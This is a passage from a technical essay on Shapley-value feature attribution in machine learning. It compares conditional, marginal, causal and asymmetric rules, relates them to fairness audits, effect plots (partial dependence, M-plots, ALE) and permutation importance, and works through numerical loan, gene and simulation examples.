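Suppose the model outputs y², and the input to explain is the rare row (x, y) = (5, 5). The output is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, so the attributions must sum to about 22.5. Only one row has x = 5, so knowing either x or y is enough to determine the output. Each feature therefore gets about 11.25, although the model does not use x.

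Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a fairness auditor could take such an attribution as evidence that a model uses a forbidden feature, and wrongly accuse a lender that obeyed the rule.

Their second dataset concerns demand monotonicity. This property says that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature, with everything else fixed, should not lower its attribution. The model is 100x + y, and the data consist of three equally likely rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with outputs 101, 100 and 1, which average about 67.3.

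For the input (1, 0), learning that y = 0 raises the expected output from 67.3 to 100, because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1. If x is already known, learning that y = 0 lowers the expected output from 100.5 to 100. The conditional attribution to y is the average of these changes, about +16.1. For the input (1, 1), learning that y = 1 lowers the expected output from 67.3 to 51, because x is then 0 half the time, and the conditional attribution to y is about −7.9. Raising y from 0 to 1 therefore lowers its conditional attribution by 24 points, even though the model's output increases with y. The marginal attribution increases with y, as expected, from −0.67 to +0.33.

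These tables are deliberately extreme, but the problem also occurs with ordinary data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used Lasso regression, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The model kept three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the other seven still got nonzero conditional attributions.

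This shows that the problem arises with a simple model and a standard dataset, but it does not show how much of the credit reflects correlation. Many of the patients' measurements are nearly unique, and exact matching splits credit equally when values rarely repeat, so some of the seven features' credit may come from that equal split.

Chen and colleagues (2020) give a cleaner example because they estimate the conditional expectations from the means and covariances of the features instead of looking for exact matches. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal attribution was zero, but its conditional attribution was clearly nonzero because it is correlated with features that the model does use. The covariance method also has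 a weakness, because it treats the features as normally distributed.

Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of attribution on linear models with normally distributed features, setting some coefficients to zero and measuring the errors over 1,000 runs. They repeated the exercise with linear models fitted to smartphone motion data. The marginal attributions had much smaller errors. But the experiments defined the "true" attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal attribution of a linear model. They therefore measure how far conditional attributions depart from that standard, without testing whether the standard is right. Janzing and colleagues justify the standard with a separate argument about causation.

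### Do conditional attributions violate linearity?

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim, incorrectly, that the conditional attributions for two models need not add up to those for their sum, which would violate linearity.

Their example uses the three-row dataset again, with the models y² and x and their sum, y² + x. They treat y² as a function of y alone, which gives y all 22.5 points, and x as a function of x alone, which gives y nothing. The sum is a function of both features, and its output is 30 at (5, 5) and about 3.5 on average. Each feature determines the output by itself, so each gets half of the 26.5 difference, or 13.25. Since 22.5 + 0 is not 13.25, they conclude that linearity fails.

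But the calculation changes the list of features halfway through. If both features are on the list every time, the attributions do add up:

| Model | Features on the list | Attribution to x | Attribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² | y | not listed | 22.5 |
| x | x | 4 | not listed |
| y² | x and y | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | x and y | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | x and y | 13.25 | 13.25 |

The last three rows satisfy linearity, since 11.25 + 2 = 13.25 for both features. Sundararajan and Najmi calculated the 11.25 for their first counterexample.

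This follows from linearity. For a fixed dataset and a fixed list of features, the conditional expectation of a sum of models is the sum of their conditional expectations, so the game for the summed model is the sum of the individual games. Kumar and colleagues note this for both the conditional and the marginal rule. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of the values of v, so the attributions add in the same way. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) builds on this by treating conditional attributions as a linear operator on models.

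Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data, for an average of two small decision trees. An exact calculation with the same data and the same list of features for all three models could not produce these failures. A tree of depth two tests at most three features, so they probably explained each tree using only the features it tests, as they did in the table. Conditional attributions can be added across the trees of an ensemble, provided that every tree's attributions cover the full list of features.

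The example shows that adding a feature to the list can change the other features' conditional attributions, even if the model does not use the added feature. Marginal attributions do not have this problem, because an unused feature is a dummy in the marginal game, and adding a dummy leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues work out what happens when someone adds an exact copy of an existing feature. Suppose the lender's files also record spending in euros, and the model ignores that column. The first of the two spending figures to arrive brings all the information, and the second brings none. Income now comes before both of them in only a third of the orders, where it used to come before spending in half. For the applicant with high income and high spending, the results are:

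| | Conditional, two features | Conditional, with the copy | Marginal, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +18 | +16 | +30 |
| Spending | +2 | +2 | −10 |
| Spending in euros | not listed | +2 | 0 |

The model, the applicant and the score are the same in every column. Adding a redundant feature moved 2 points from income to spending, which now gets 4 points in total under its two names. The survey data show the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the features to be explained, the importance of the features the model does use fell.

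Anyone who reports conditional attributions therefore has to decide which features to include, and the model does not determine that choice. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature that is perfectly correlated with an innocuous one. If one auditor included both features and another included only one, they would report different attributions for the same model, even if both calculated correctly.

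## Explaining the model, the data or the world

The counterexamples show that conditional attributions give credit to features the model doesn't use, but they don't explain why that should count as a mistake. Janzing and colleagues give a reason based on what it means to change an input to a program. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, much recent methodological work uses the marginal rule because of their argument.

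### The causal argument for the marginal rule

The argument starts from a distinction between an applicant's real attributes, such as her monthly income, and the numbers someone copies into the program.

The rest of the argument has three premises:

1. The program's inputs cause its output. This holds whatever causes what outside the computer. A disease causes its symptoms, but in a program that predicts the disease from the symptoms, the numbers typed in still determine the number that comes out.
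2. To find out what a set S of features contributes, we set those inputs to the applicant's values and leave the other inputs alone. A "dropped" feature is therefore one on which we do not intervene.
3. Setting one input does not change the others, because each input gets its value from its own attribute and not from the other inputs.

It follows that the inputs we leave alone keep their usual distribution in the population. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable, as opposed to observing its value. In this notation the conclusion is

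E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal v(S). The intervention breaks the link between the inputs in S and the other inputs, but those other inputs stay correlated with one another, so their values should all come from the same past file. Janzing and colleagues credit the main ideas to 2016 work by Datta, Sen and Zick.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is hard to dispute. The third can fail if the program calculates one feature from others, such as the ratio of spending to income, because typing in a new income then changes the ratio too. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which assumes that we want to know how the program responds to its inputs. Someone who wants to know what an applicant's spending indicates about her likely score has no reason to accept it.

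The simulations and the smartphone test do not settle the matter either, because their "true" attribution, b(x − mean) for a feature with coefficient b, is the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues write the model's output minus its average as a sum of such terms, one per feature, and take each term as that feature's attribution. But the total can be divided in other ways. For example, the loan applicant's total of 20 can be split into 30 and −10 or into 18 and 2.

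### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues replied in 2020 that neither rule is right in general. An attribution can be true to the model or true to the data, and the choice depends on its purpose. They tested this on two applications, one for each choice.

In the first example, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by their marginal Shapley values and, separately, by their conditional ones. Following each ranking, they set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

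This result was also close to guaranteed. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its mean removes exactly b(x − mean) from the log odds, which is the feature's marginal attribution. Still, someone might really want to know which entries on the form are responsible for the high predicted risk, and the test matches that question. The conditional ranking does worse because, for some applicants, it ranks features highly that have little or no effect on the prediction.

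In the second application, the researcher uses the model to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random. They simulated each patient's drug response by adding random noise to the total activity of those 40 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. At every position, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

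This is probably because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it sometimes keeps the wrong one. Marginal attributions then give the true gene no credit. Conditional attributions give some credit to the whole group, including the true gene but also the correlated genes that don't affect the outcome.

Changing the model has much the same effect. Elastic Net regression tends to share weight among correlated features. Marginal attributions found more of the 40 genes for an Elastic Net model than for the Lasso model, and Chen and colleagues judged this approach about as effective as conditional attributions for Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

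The gene experiment is therefore weaker support for conditional attributions than it first appears. It shows that spreading credit helps when a sparse model has picked arbitrarily among correlated features, but credit can be spread without relying on the attribution method. The setting was also favourable, because every true gene affected the response directly and by the same amount per unit of activity. In real data, a gene can be correlated with a drug response because both depend on something nobody measured, and neither conditional nor marginal attributions would reveal this.

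Sarpong and Commey make a similar distinction, recommending the marginal rule for debugging and the conditional rule for predictive importance in the observed population. Chen and colleagues add that most uses of explanation methods are meant to explain the model itself, which favours the marginal rule.

### Proxies and fairness audits

In the mortality model, conditional attributions credited body mass index, which was not an input. Chen and colleagues suggest this could be useful, because a model may still depend on a sensitive feature through other features after its developers have removed it. Kumar and colleagues call the disagreement about such credit the "indirect influence" debate.

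*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) counts influence through proxies as real influence. To measure the influence of gender, for example, the auditor changes the other columns as little as possible until nobody can predict gender from them, and runs the same model on the altered data. Any fall in accuracy counts as the influence of gender, whether the model used gender itself or a proxy. Kumar and colleagues point out that the conditional rule follows the same principle, since it credits a feature for helping to predict the others. They also cite the opposing view of Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output.

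Proxies are a real problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that deleting a protected attribute does little good when other features encode it, as browsing histories and the names on résumés can encode gender. In redlining, the classic American case, lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so excluded Black residents without having to ask about race.

Suppose that in some town all the high earners are men and all the low earners are women, in equal numbers. Lender A approves high earners and never looks at gender. Lender B approves men and never looks at income. This is the two-feature copying example again, with an output of 1 for approval. For a man with a high income, the attributions are:

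| | Income, conditional | Gender, conditional | Income, marginal | Gender, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| Lender B | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ½ |

An auditor enforcing a rule against using gender needs to tell the two lenders apart, and can do so with the marginal attributions but not the conditional ones. If the auditor can run the models, an even simpler test is to change the gender on an application and see whether the decision changes.

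An auditor worried about women being shut out of credit would object to both lenders, since each rejects every woman in town. Lender A's marginal attribution of zero would falsely reassure this auditor. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a similar real case in a neural network trained on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Race had an average SHAP importance of only 0.010, calculated with the marginal rule. Yet the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, so the network gave one racial group the favourable prediction only 56% as often as another.

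So crediting an unused feature is an error if we read the credit as describing the model's formula, but a finding if we read it as describing who gets high scores. The credit is still an awkward way to report that finding. In the town, learning that an applicant is a man raises the expected output by ½, but gender gets a conditional attribution of only ¼ because it shares the credit with income. Comparing the average scores of men and women gives the gap directly. The credit alone also doesn't show that the model treats women unfairly, because the same credit appears whether the connecting feature is a legitimate criterion or a pretext.

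Raskutti and colleagues show that "fairness" covers many different requirements. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of predictions. A Shapley value of zero for gender, whether marginal or conditional, does not establish any of these.

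Attributions can still help an auditor less directly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, trains a second classifier to predict each person's protected group from the attributions alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the audited model fails the test. This can catch a model that favours women on one feature and penalizes them on another, so that overall approval rates are equal.

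The test is strict, though. In a linear model, each marginal attribution is the feature's value, shifted and rescaled, so the classifier can recover the group whenever the features the model uses reveal it. A lender that used only income would fail wherever men and women earn different amounts. Ferrara intends this, because the standard also forbids indirect dependence. An auditor who accepts income as a fair criterion would need a different test, such as another of Ferrara's, which checks whether a ranking still depends on the protected attribute after accounting for the task-relevant features.

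Audits of a single model have a further weakness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a proxy, such as zip code, that is strongly correlated with an unprotected feature, such as income, and about equally important. Retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their ranking, so an audit of one model flags the proxy about half the time. The paper suggests training many models and combining their attributions, which makes sense if the auditor is judging how the lender builds models. But if the auditor is judging the one model the lender uses, an attribution may describe that model correctly even though another seed would have produced a different attribution.

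### Acting on an attribution

A rejected applicant who reads an attribution as advice needs to know the effect of changing something in her life, which neither the conditional nor the marginal version measures.

Suppose that income affects spending in the lender's town, and that nothing else explains the correlation between them. The five low earners in the files have an average score of 16, and the five high earners have an average of 64. Raising the low earners' incomes would therefore raise their average score by 48 points. The formula would give a rise of 60 if their spending stayed the same, but some of them would start to spend more, which would lower the average by 12 points. For the applicant with high income and high spending, income has a marginal attribution of +30 and a conditional one of +18, neither of which matches 48 or 60.

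The mismatch has two causes. Both attributions compare the applicant with a population average, in which half the people already have high incomes, and neither models a pay rise. The marginal rule changes the income on the form without letting it affect anything else. The conditional rule describes what we learn from seeing a high income. In this town, that happens to match the effects of a high income, but the rule also raises the expected income when spending is high, even though spending more doesn't raise a person's income.

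With a nonlinear model, even the sign of an attribution can mislead people about which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has an attribution of +2 under either rule. An output of 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it. But this person might conclude from their above-average x and large positive attribution that raising x further would help.

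A change in the model's score also doesn't necessarily mean a change in the outcome it predicts. A model that predicts infection from body temperature will give a lower risk to a patient who has taken fever-reducing medicine, even though the patient is still infected. Janzing and colleagues state that their causal claims concern only the model's output, not any property of the outside world.

### Adding a causal graph

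Some attribution methods do try to include the effects of real-world features on one another. *Causal Shapley Values* rejects the separation between attributes and program inputs with which the argument for the marginal rule began. Its objection is that marginal attributions ignore root causes that act through other features, such as a genetic marker that matters only through its effect on a patient's measurements. Its value function is

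v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This looks like the earlier formula, but "do" now means changing the real attributes, so other attributes may change as a result. To calculate it, someone must supply a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

If income affects spending in the loan example, setting income to high makes high spending more likely, so v({income}) is 64, as under the conditional rule. Setting spending to high does nothing to income, so v({spending}) is 30, as under the marginal rule. The two-feature Shapley formula then gives

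income: ½ (64 − 40) + ½ (60 − 30) = +27

spending: ½ (30 − 40) + ½ (60 − 64) = −7

The +27 for income is the sum of a direct effect of +30, which is the marginal attribution, and an indirect effect of −3. The indirect effect arises in only one of the two orders, when income comes first. In that order, setting income to high lowers the expected score by 6 points through extra spending, which averages to −3 over the two orders.

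The answer would be different with a different causal graph. People with big bills might take on extra shifts, so that spending affects income. Living in an expensive city might raise both pay and bills, without either affecting the other. Income and spending might also affect each other.

| Causal story | v({income}) | v({spending}) | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects spending | 64 | 30 | +27 | −7 |
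| Spending affects income | 70 | 48 | +21 | −1 |
| A common cause affects both | 70 | 30 | +30 | −10 |
| Each affects the other | 64 | 48 | +18 | +2 |

The model, the applicant and the ten files are the same in every row. The third row matches the marginal attributions and the fourth matches the conditional ones, and *Causal Shapley Values* proves that this holds in general. Causal attributions can also break sensitivity(b), since an unused feature gets credit if it affects a feature that the model uses. Unlike conditional attributions, they give an unused feature no credit if its correlation with a used feature comes only from a common cause.

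*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) had already proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. It keeps the conditional rule but averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If income affects spending, only the order with income first remains, so income gets 64 − 40 = +24 and spending gets 60 − 64 = −4. This gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom, under which players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.

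The choice of order can greatly change an explanation. In a neural network that predicts income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status, occupation and working hours, sex had the largest value, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy.

The opposite order gives a fairness test. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department. They treated the choice of department as a legitimate influence and placed it before gender, so that gender could get credit only for what the department did not explain. Gender got a value of zero when department and test scores alone determined admission, and a nonzero value when unrecorded referrals also favoured men. The test worked because the experimenters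 knew how the data arose. In practice, someone must decide on non-statistical grounds which influences are legitimate.

Unlike causal values, asymmetric values cannot distinguish a common cause from mutual influence, because they use the conditional rule. They can also change abruptly when the analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½ even if the first has no influence on the second, while the causal values remain at ¼.

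*Causal Shapley Values* illustrates the practical difference with predictions of bicycle rentals in Washington. It compares 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 °C, which is cool for October and mild for December. The predictions were also similar, at 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal attributions explained both days almost entirely by temperature, so the two explanations were nearly identical. Asymmetric attributions gave most of the credit to the season, because the season affects the temperature. Causal attributions credited both season and temperature, and explained the two days differently. The paper prefers the causal version because it is closer to how people explain events, but leaves it to future user studies to check whether practitioners agree.

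All these methods depend on the graph being right. *shapr* (2025) describes software that needs less than a full graph. The user puts the features into ordered groups and, for causal values, states whether a common cause explains the correlations within each group. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead tries to learn the graph from data, then weights each attribution by the estimated strength of the feature's effect. Learning the graph this way cannot always work. For example, all four causal stories fit the lender's ten files equally well, so no algorithm could choose among them from those files alone. Frye and colleagues advise using causal information only after a subject expert has verified it.

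Causal Shapley values divide up the model's prediction, even with the right graph. Dividing up a real outcome, such as whether the applicant repays, requires a causal model of that outcome. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) divides up the outcome Y using v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. It uses "do-Shapley values" and "causal Shapley values" as two names for the same quantity, but they are the same only if Y is the model's output.

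The table below matches questions about the loan model with the attribution, if any, that answers them.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the model use gender? | A nonzero marginal attribution shows that it does, but a zero does not show that it doesn't. Changing gender on the form and rerunning the model is a more direct test. |
| How did each number on the form move this score away from the average? | Marginal attribution |
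| How much does each fact about the applicant change the score we expect, averaged over the orders in which we might learn the facts? | Conditional attribution |
| Do men get higher scores than women? | No attribution. Compare the average scores. |
| Do the other features reveal gender? | No attribution. Try to predict gender from them. |
| What would the score be with a different income on the form? | No attribution. Run the model again. |
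| How much credit does income deserve, including its effect through spending? | Causal Shapley value, or an asymmetric one to give the root cause all the credit for the indirect effect. Both need a correct causal graph. |
| Is gender informative about the score beyond what a legitimate feature explains? | Asymmetric Shapley value with the legitimate feature placed first |
| How would a pay rise change the score? | No attribution. Use a causal model to predict the new inputs, then run the loan model on them. |
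| Would a pay rise make the applicant more likely to repay? | No attribution of the score. This needs an experiment or a causal model of repayment. |

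## The same confusion in effect plots and importance scores

The loan attributions explain one applicant's score, but a lender may also want to know how its model treats spending in general. An effect plot is a curve showing how the output varies with one feature, and an importance score is a number measuring how much the model relies on that feature. Both require deciding how to handle the other features, so the lender must again choose between marginal and conditional averaging.

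### Three curves

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. It shows the marginal v({j}) for every value of feature j instead of only one applicant's:

PD_j(x) = E[f(x, X_rest)]

For example, the point for high spending is the average score when every past file has "high" on the spending line.

An M-plot averages the scores of the people who really have that value:

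M_j(x) = E[f(X) | X_j = x]

An M plot shows the conditional v({j}), although the M stands for "marginal". Apley (2016) explains in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that the name comes from ignoring the other features, and that some software also calls partial dependence plots "marginal plots".

Apley's own proposal, which he later published with Jingyu Zhu, is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. It averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. The calculation has three steps:

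1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model with the feature at the top of the interval and again with it at the bottom, keeping the person's other features as they are. Average the differences within each interval.
3. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.

With very narrow intervals, this becomes

ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_j (X) | X_j = z ] dz − constant

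The integral runs from the feature's lowest value up to x, and the constant makes the curve average zero.

The lender's ten files give these results for spending:

| | Partial dependence | M-plot | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low spending | 50 | 32 | +10 |
| High spending | 30 | 48 | −10 |
| Change | −20 | +16 | −20 |

The model deducts 20 points for high spending, and two of the curves fall by 20. The M-plot rises by 16 because most big spenders have high incomes.

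### Averaging outputs and averaging differences

The contrast is starker when the model does not use a feature at all. Let f = x₁, where both features are standard normal with correlation r. All three curves for x₁ are straight lines with slope 1. For the unused x₂ they are:

| Curve | Value at x₂ | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | The mean of X₁, which is 0 | Flat |
| M-plot | The mean of X₁ among cases with this x₂, which is r x₂ | Slope r |
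| ALE | The sum of differences that are all 0 | Flat |

When two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the model uses only one of them, the M-plot for the ignored feature is almost as steep as the M-plot for the one the model uses.

Conditioning alone does not explain why the M-plot shows an effect for x₂, because the ALE plot also uses the conditional distribution and shows none. The M-plot averages outputs, which are higher among people with a high x₂ because their x₁ tends to be high too. ALE averages the differences between two outputs for the same person, with x₂ changed and x₁ held fixed. These differences are all zero because the output does not depend on x₂, so their average is zero whatever the weights.

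Conditional attributions of single predictions also subtract one value of v from another, but each value is an average over a different group of people, and the groups can differ in their other features.

The same cancellation happens in any model that adds up separate effects. Apley's example is f = x₁ + x₂². Moving x₁ from one end of an interval to the other changes the output by the width of the interval, because the person's x₂² is the same in both outputs and cancels. The ALE plot therefore recovers the straight line for x₁. The M-plot shows x₁ plus the average of X₂² among people with that value of x₁.

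If features interact, the ALE curve does depend on their correlation. Suppose f = x₁x₂, again with standard normal features. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages rz among people with x₁ = z. Adding up these average slopes gives an ALE curve of r(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley's 2016 text omits the factor of ½.) The partial dependence curve is flat at zero for both features, although the model uses both. Apley doubts that either curve means much by itself here and advises looking at the two features together.

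ALE also has a practical advantage, because it runs the model only near real cases. Apley demonstrated this with 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. He calculated the outcome as x₁ + x₂² and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves came close to the true effects, but the partial dependence curves did not, because they averaged in the tree's predictions for combinations such as a low x₁ with a high x₂, where there were no data. The same happened with neural networks fitted to 50 noisy versions of the data.

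These tests compare each curve with the function that generated the data. The partial dependence plot correctly averaged the tree's outputs, including those in the regions without data, but it was misleading about the relationship in the training data.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance scores a feature by how much worse the model predicts after someone shuffles that feature's column. Leo Breiman, another statistician, introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. As a formula, it is

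E[L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

where y is the true outcome and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Shuffling gives each person a value from the whole population, so this is marginal averaging. Conditional permutation importance instead draws the new value from the feature's distribution given the person's other features.

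Suppose the outcome is x₁ and the model f = x₁ predicts it perfectly. Shuffling x₁ replaces it with an independent draw, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. If the new value is instead drawn conditional on the person's x₂, its variance is only 1 − r², and the error rises to 2(1 − r²), which is 0.38 when r = 0.9. x₂ scores zero both ways because the model doesn't use it.

So conditioning understates the importance of the used feature here, whereas in attributions it wrongly gives credit to the unused one. As r approaches 1, the conditional importance of x₁ approaches zero, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

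Free shuffling measures how much accuracy this model would lose if a fault scrambled one column. Conditional shuffling measures how much of its accuracy depends on information found only in that column.

A zero is easier to interpret if the score measures changes in the model's output rather than in its accuracy. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the average squared change in output under free shuffling is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. Squared changes cannot cancel the way positive and negative terms in a marginal Shapley value can. For a model that predicts perfectly, this average equals permutation importance under squared error, but for other models the two can differ. For example, if a model predicts from a column of pure noise, shuffling that column changes the output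 but does not make the predictions worse on average.

### What free shuffling does to flexible models

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that free shuffling gives misleading scores when a flexible model has correlated inputs. They simulated an outcome from ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

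In 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 cases, only x₁ and x₂ were correlated with each other. Random forests, neural networks and linear models were fitted to the datasets, and the features were then ranked by permutation importance.

With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, whose coefficients are the same, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The linear models kept the right order. Hooker and colleagues prove that a linear model's permutation importance depends only on each feature's coefficient and variance, so correlation cannot affect it once the model is fitted.

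More data reduced the problem but did not always remove it. In a second simulation, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4, with 1 as the least important. When the correlation was high, their average rank fell as the datasets grew but never dropped below 5, even with 5,000 cases.

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues fitted forests to an outcome that depended only on x₁, and included a second feature, x₂, that was correlated with x₁. The data lay along the diagonal of a square, but shuffling x₂ spread the test points over the whole square. In the empty corners, each tree predicts an average of training cases from somewhere on the diagonal. Some trees use cases with a similar x₁ and others use cases with a similar x₂, so the forest's prediction there depends on both features. Neural networks fail differently, because their predictions in the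 corners vary widely from one fit to the next.

The forest therefore does depend on x₂, though mostly where there are no data. A positive score for x₂ is correct about the forest's function but wrong about the outcome. Hooker and colleagues say they want to learn about the underlying relationship rather than audit a fixed model. Their evidence counts against using free shuffling to learn about that relationship. Someone who must explain the forest itself could reply that the score reflects a real quirk of the forest, though it may never affect a real case.

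*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* recommends drawing the shuffled values conditionally, or retraining the model after dropping or scrambling the feature, and ideally doing both. Retraining can change the ranking a lot. In the paper's test on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when a new forest was trained without it, probably because other columns, such as the month, supplied much of the same information. But a retrained forest is a different model, so its accuracy shows whether temperature is needed for good predictions, not how much the original forest relied on it.

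### Separating the error from the change of question

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and calculated the correct conditional importance of x₁ and x₂, which was 0.1667 each with no correlation and 0.0332 each with a correlation of 0.9. Free shuffling still gave scores close to 0.1667 for the linear models and neural networks, and higher scores for the forests. Conditional shuffling gave scores close to 0.0332 for the linear models and neural networks, while the forests' scores varied more.

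Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.0332 as the truth and blame extrapolation for the gap. But extrapolation doesn't explain the gap for the linear models. The true relationship is linear, so a well-fitted linear model predicts correctly even in the empty corners, and 0.1667 is the correct importance when x₁ is shuffled freely. Only the forests' excess above 0.1667 is an extrapolation error. The score drops from 0.1667 to 0.0332 because the lower figure measures only what x₁ adds once x₂ is known.

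Extrapolation is much clearer in their second example, which uses 506 records of house prices around Boston. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Freely shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84, so the shuffled records must have produced predictions far from the actual prices. Linear regression was safe in the simulation because the simulated relationship was linear, but products of features can become very large for unusual combinations.

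Conditional shuffling cut the score for zoning from 220 to 0.72. This method predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the records and adds them back. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert every column to a normal scale so the new values stay within the observed range. When they generated the replacement values with knockoffs, another technique, the score was 54. Both methods are meant to respect the correlations in the data, but are guaranteed to do so only if the data fit a particular statistical model (a Gaussian copula). Like a conditional attribution, the score depends on how the analyst models the data.

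### Credit for an earlier time step

The M-plot's average also appears in a recent argument about forecasting models. Suppose a model takes today's and yesterday's temperatures as inputs but uses only today's to forecast tomorrow's. Yesterday's temperature matters only because it helps to predict today's. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that SHAP, "either marginal or conditional variant", will wrongly credit yesterday's temperature.

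The proof uses two time steps, with x₂ = δx₁ + noise and a model f₁ = βx₂. It scores the earlier step by how far knowing x₁ moves the expected output on average:

E| E[f₁ | X₁] − E[f₁] | = |βδ| × (average distance of X₁ from its mean)

This is positive whenever β and δ are nonzero. But E[f₁ | X₁] is the M-plot of x₁, so the score already depends on conditional averaging. Conditional Shapley values also give x₁ credit, equal to ½βδ(x₁ − E[X₁]). Marginal Shapley values give it zero, because f₁ does not use x₁.

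The paper's own experiment is consistent with this. KernelSHAP, a standard program for estimating Shapley values, gave x₁ a score of 0.00 for f₁ and 0.42 for a second model, f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁, which does use x₁. KernelSHAP failed the paper's test only on a third model, whose formula contains x₁ but whose outputs match those of f₁ on all the data.

According to the proof, the score can also be identical for f₁ and f₂, which happens if γ = −2βδ. Even conditional Shapley values differ in that case, because they also count what x₁ adds once x₂ is known, which is nothing for f₁ but something for f₂.

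The paper describes the time-series methods FIT and WinIT as more promising because they replace a missing value with one sampled conditional on the other inputs. Both correctly gave x₁ a score of zero for f₁, but they also gave it zero for f₂.

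## What goes wrong when the model is run on impossible inputs

A bank that predicts mortgage defaults might record each customer's lowest and highest account balance over the past year. Computing a marginal attribution involves combining one customer's lowest balance with another customer's highest, so in some of the resulting records the lowest balance is above the highest. The model's output for these impossible records still goes into the attribution. But the training data contains nothing to indicate what that output should be, and testing the model on real customers would never reveal that it was absurd.

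Impossible inputs also distort permutation importance in flexible models such as random forests. Frye and colleagues call this "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" the clearest reason to avoid marginal attributions.

### Simulations and bank data

Aas and colleagues start from the idea that v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's output given the known features, which is the conditional expectation. When features are dependent, the marginal average relies partly on the model's predictions for inputs far from the training data, and those predictions can be spurious.

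To test their methods, they simulated data with three or ten features and measured how far each method's attributions were from the true ones. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the marginal method worked well when the features were independent, but every conditional method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a model built from decision trees, the average error was 1.18 for the marginal method and 0.20 for the best conditional one.

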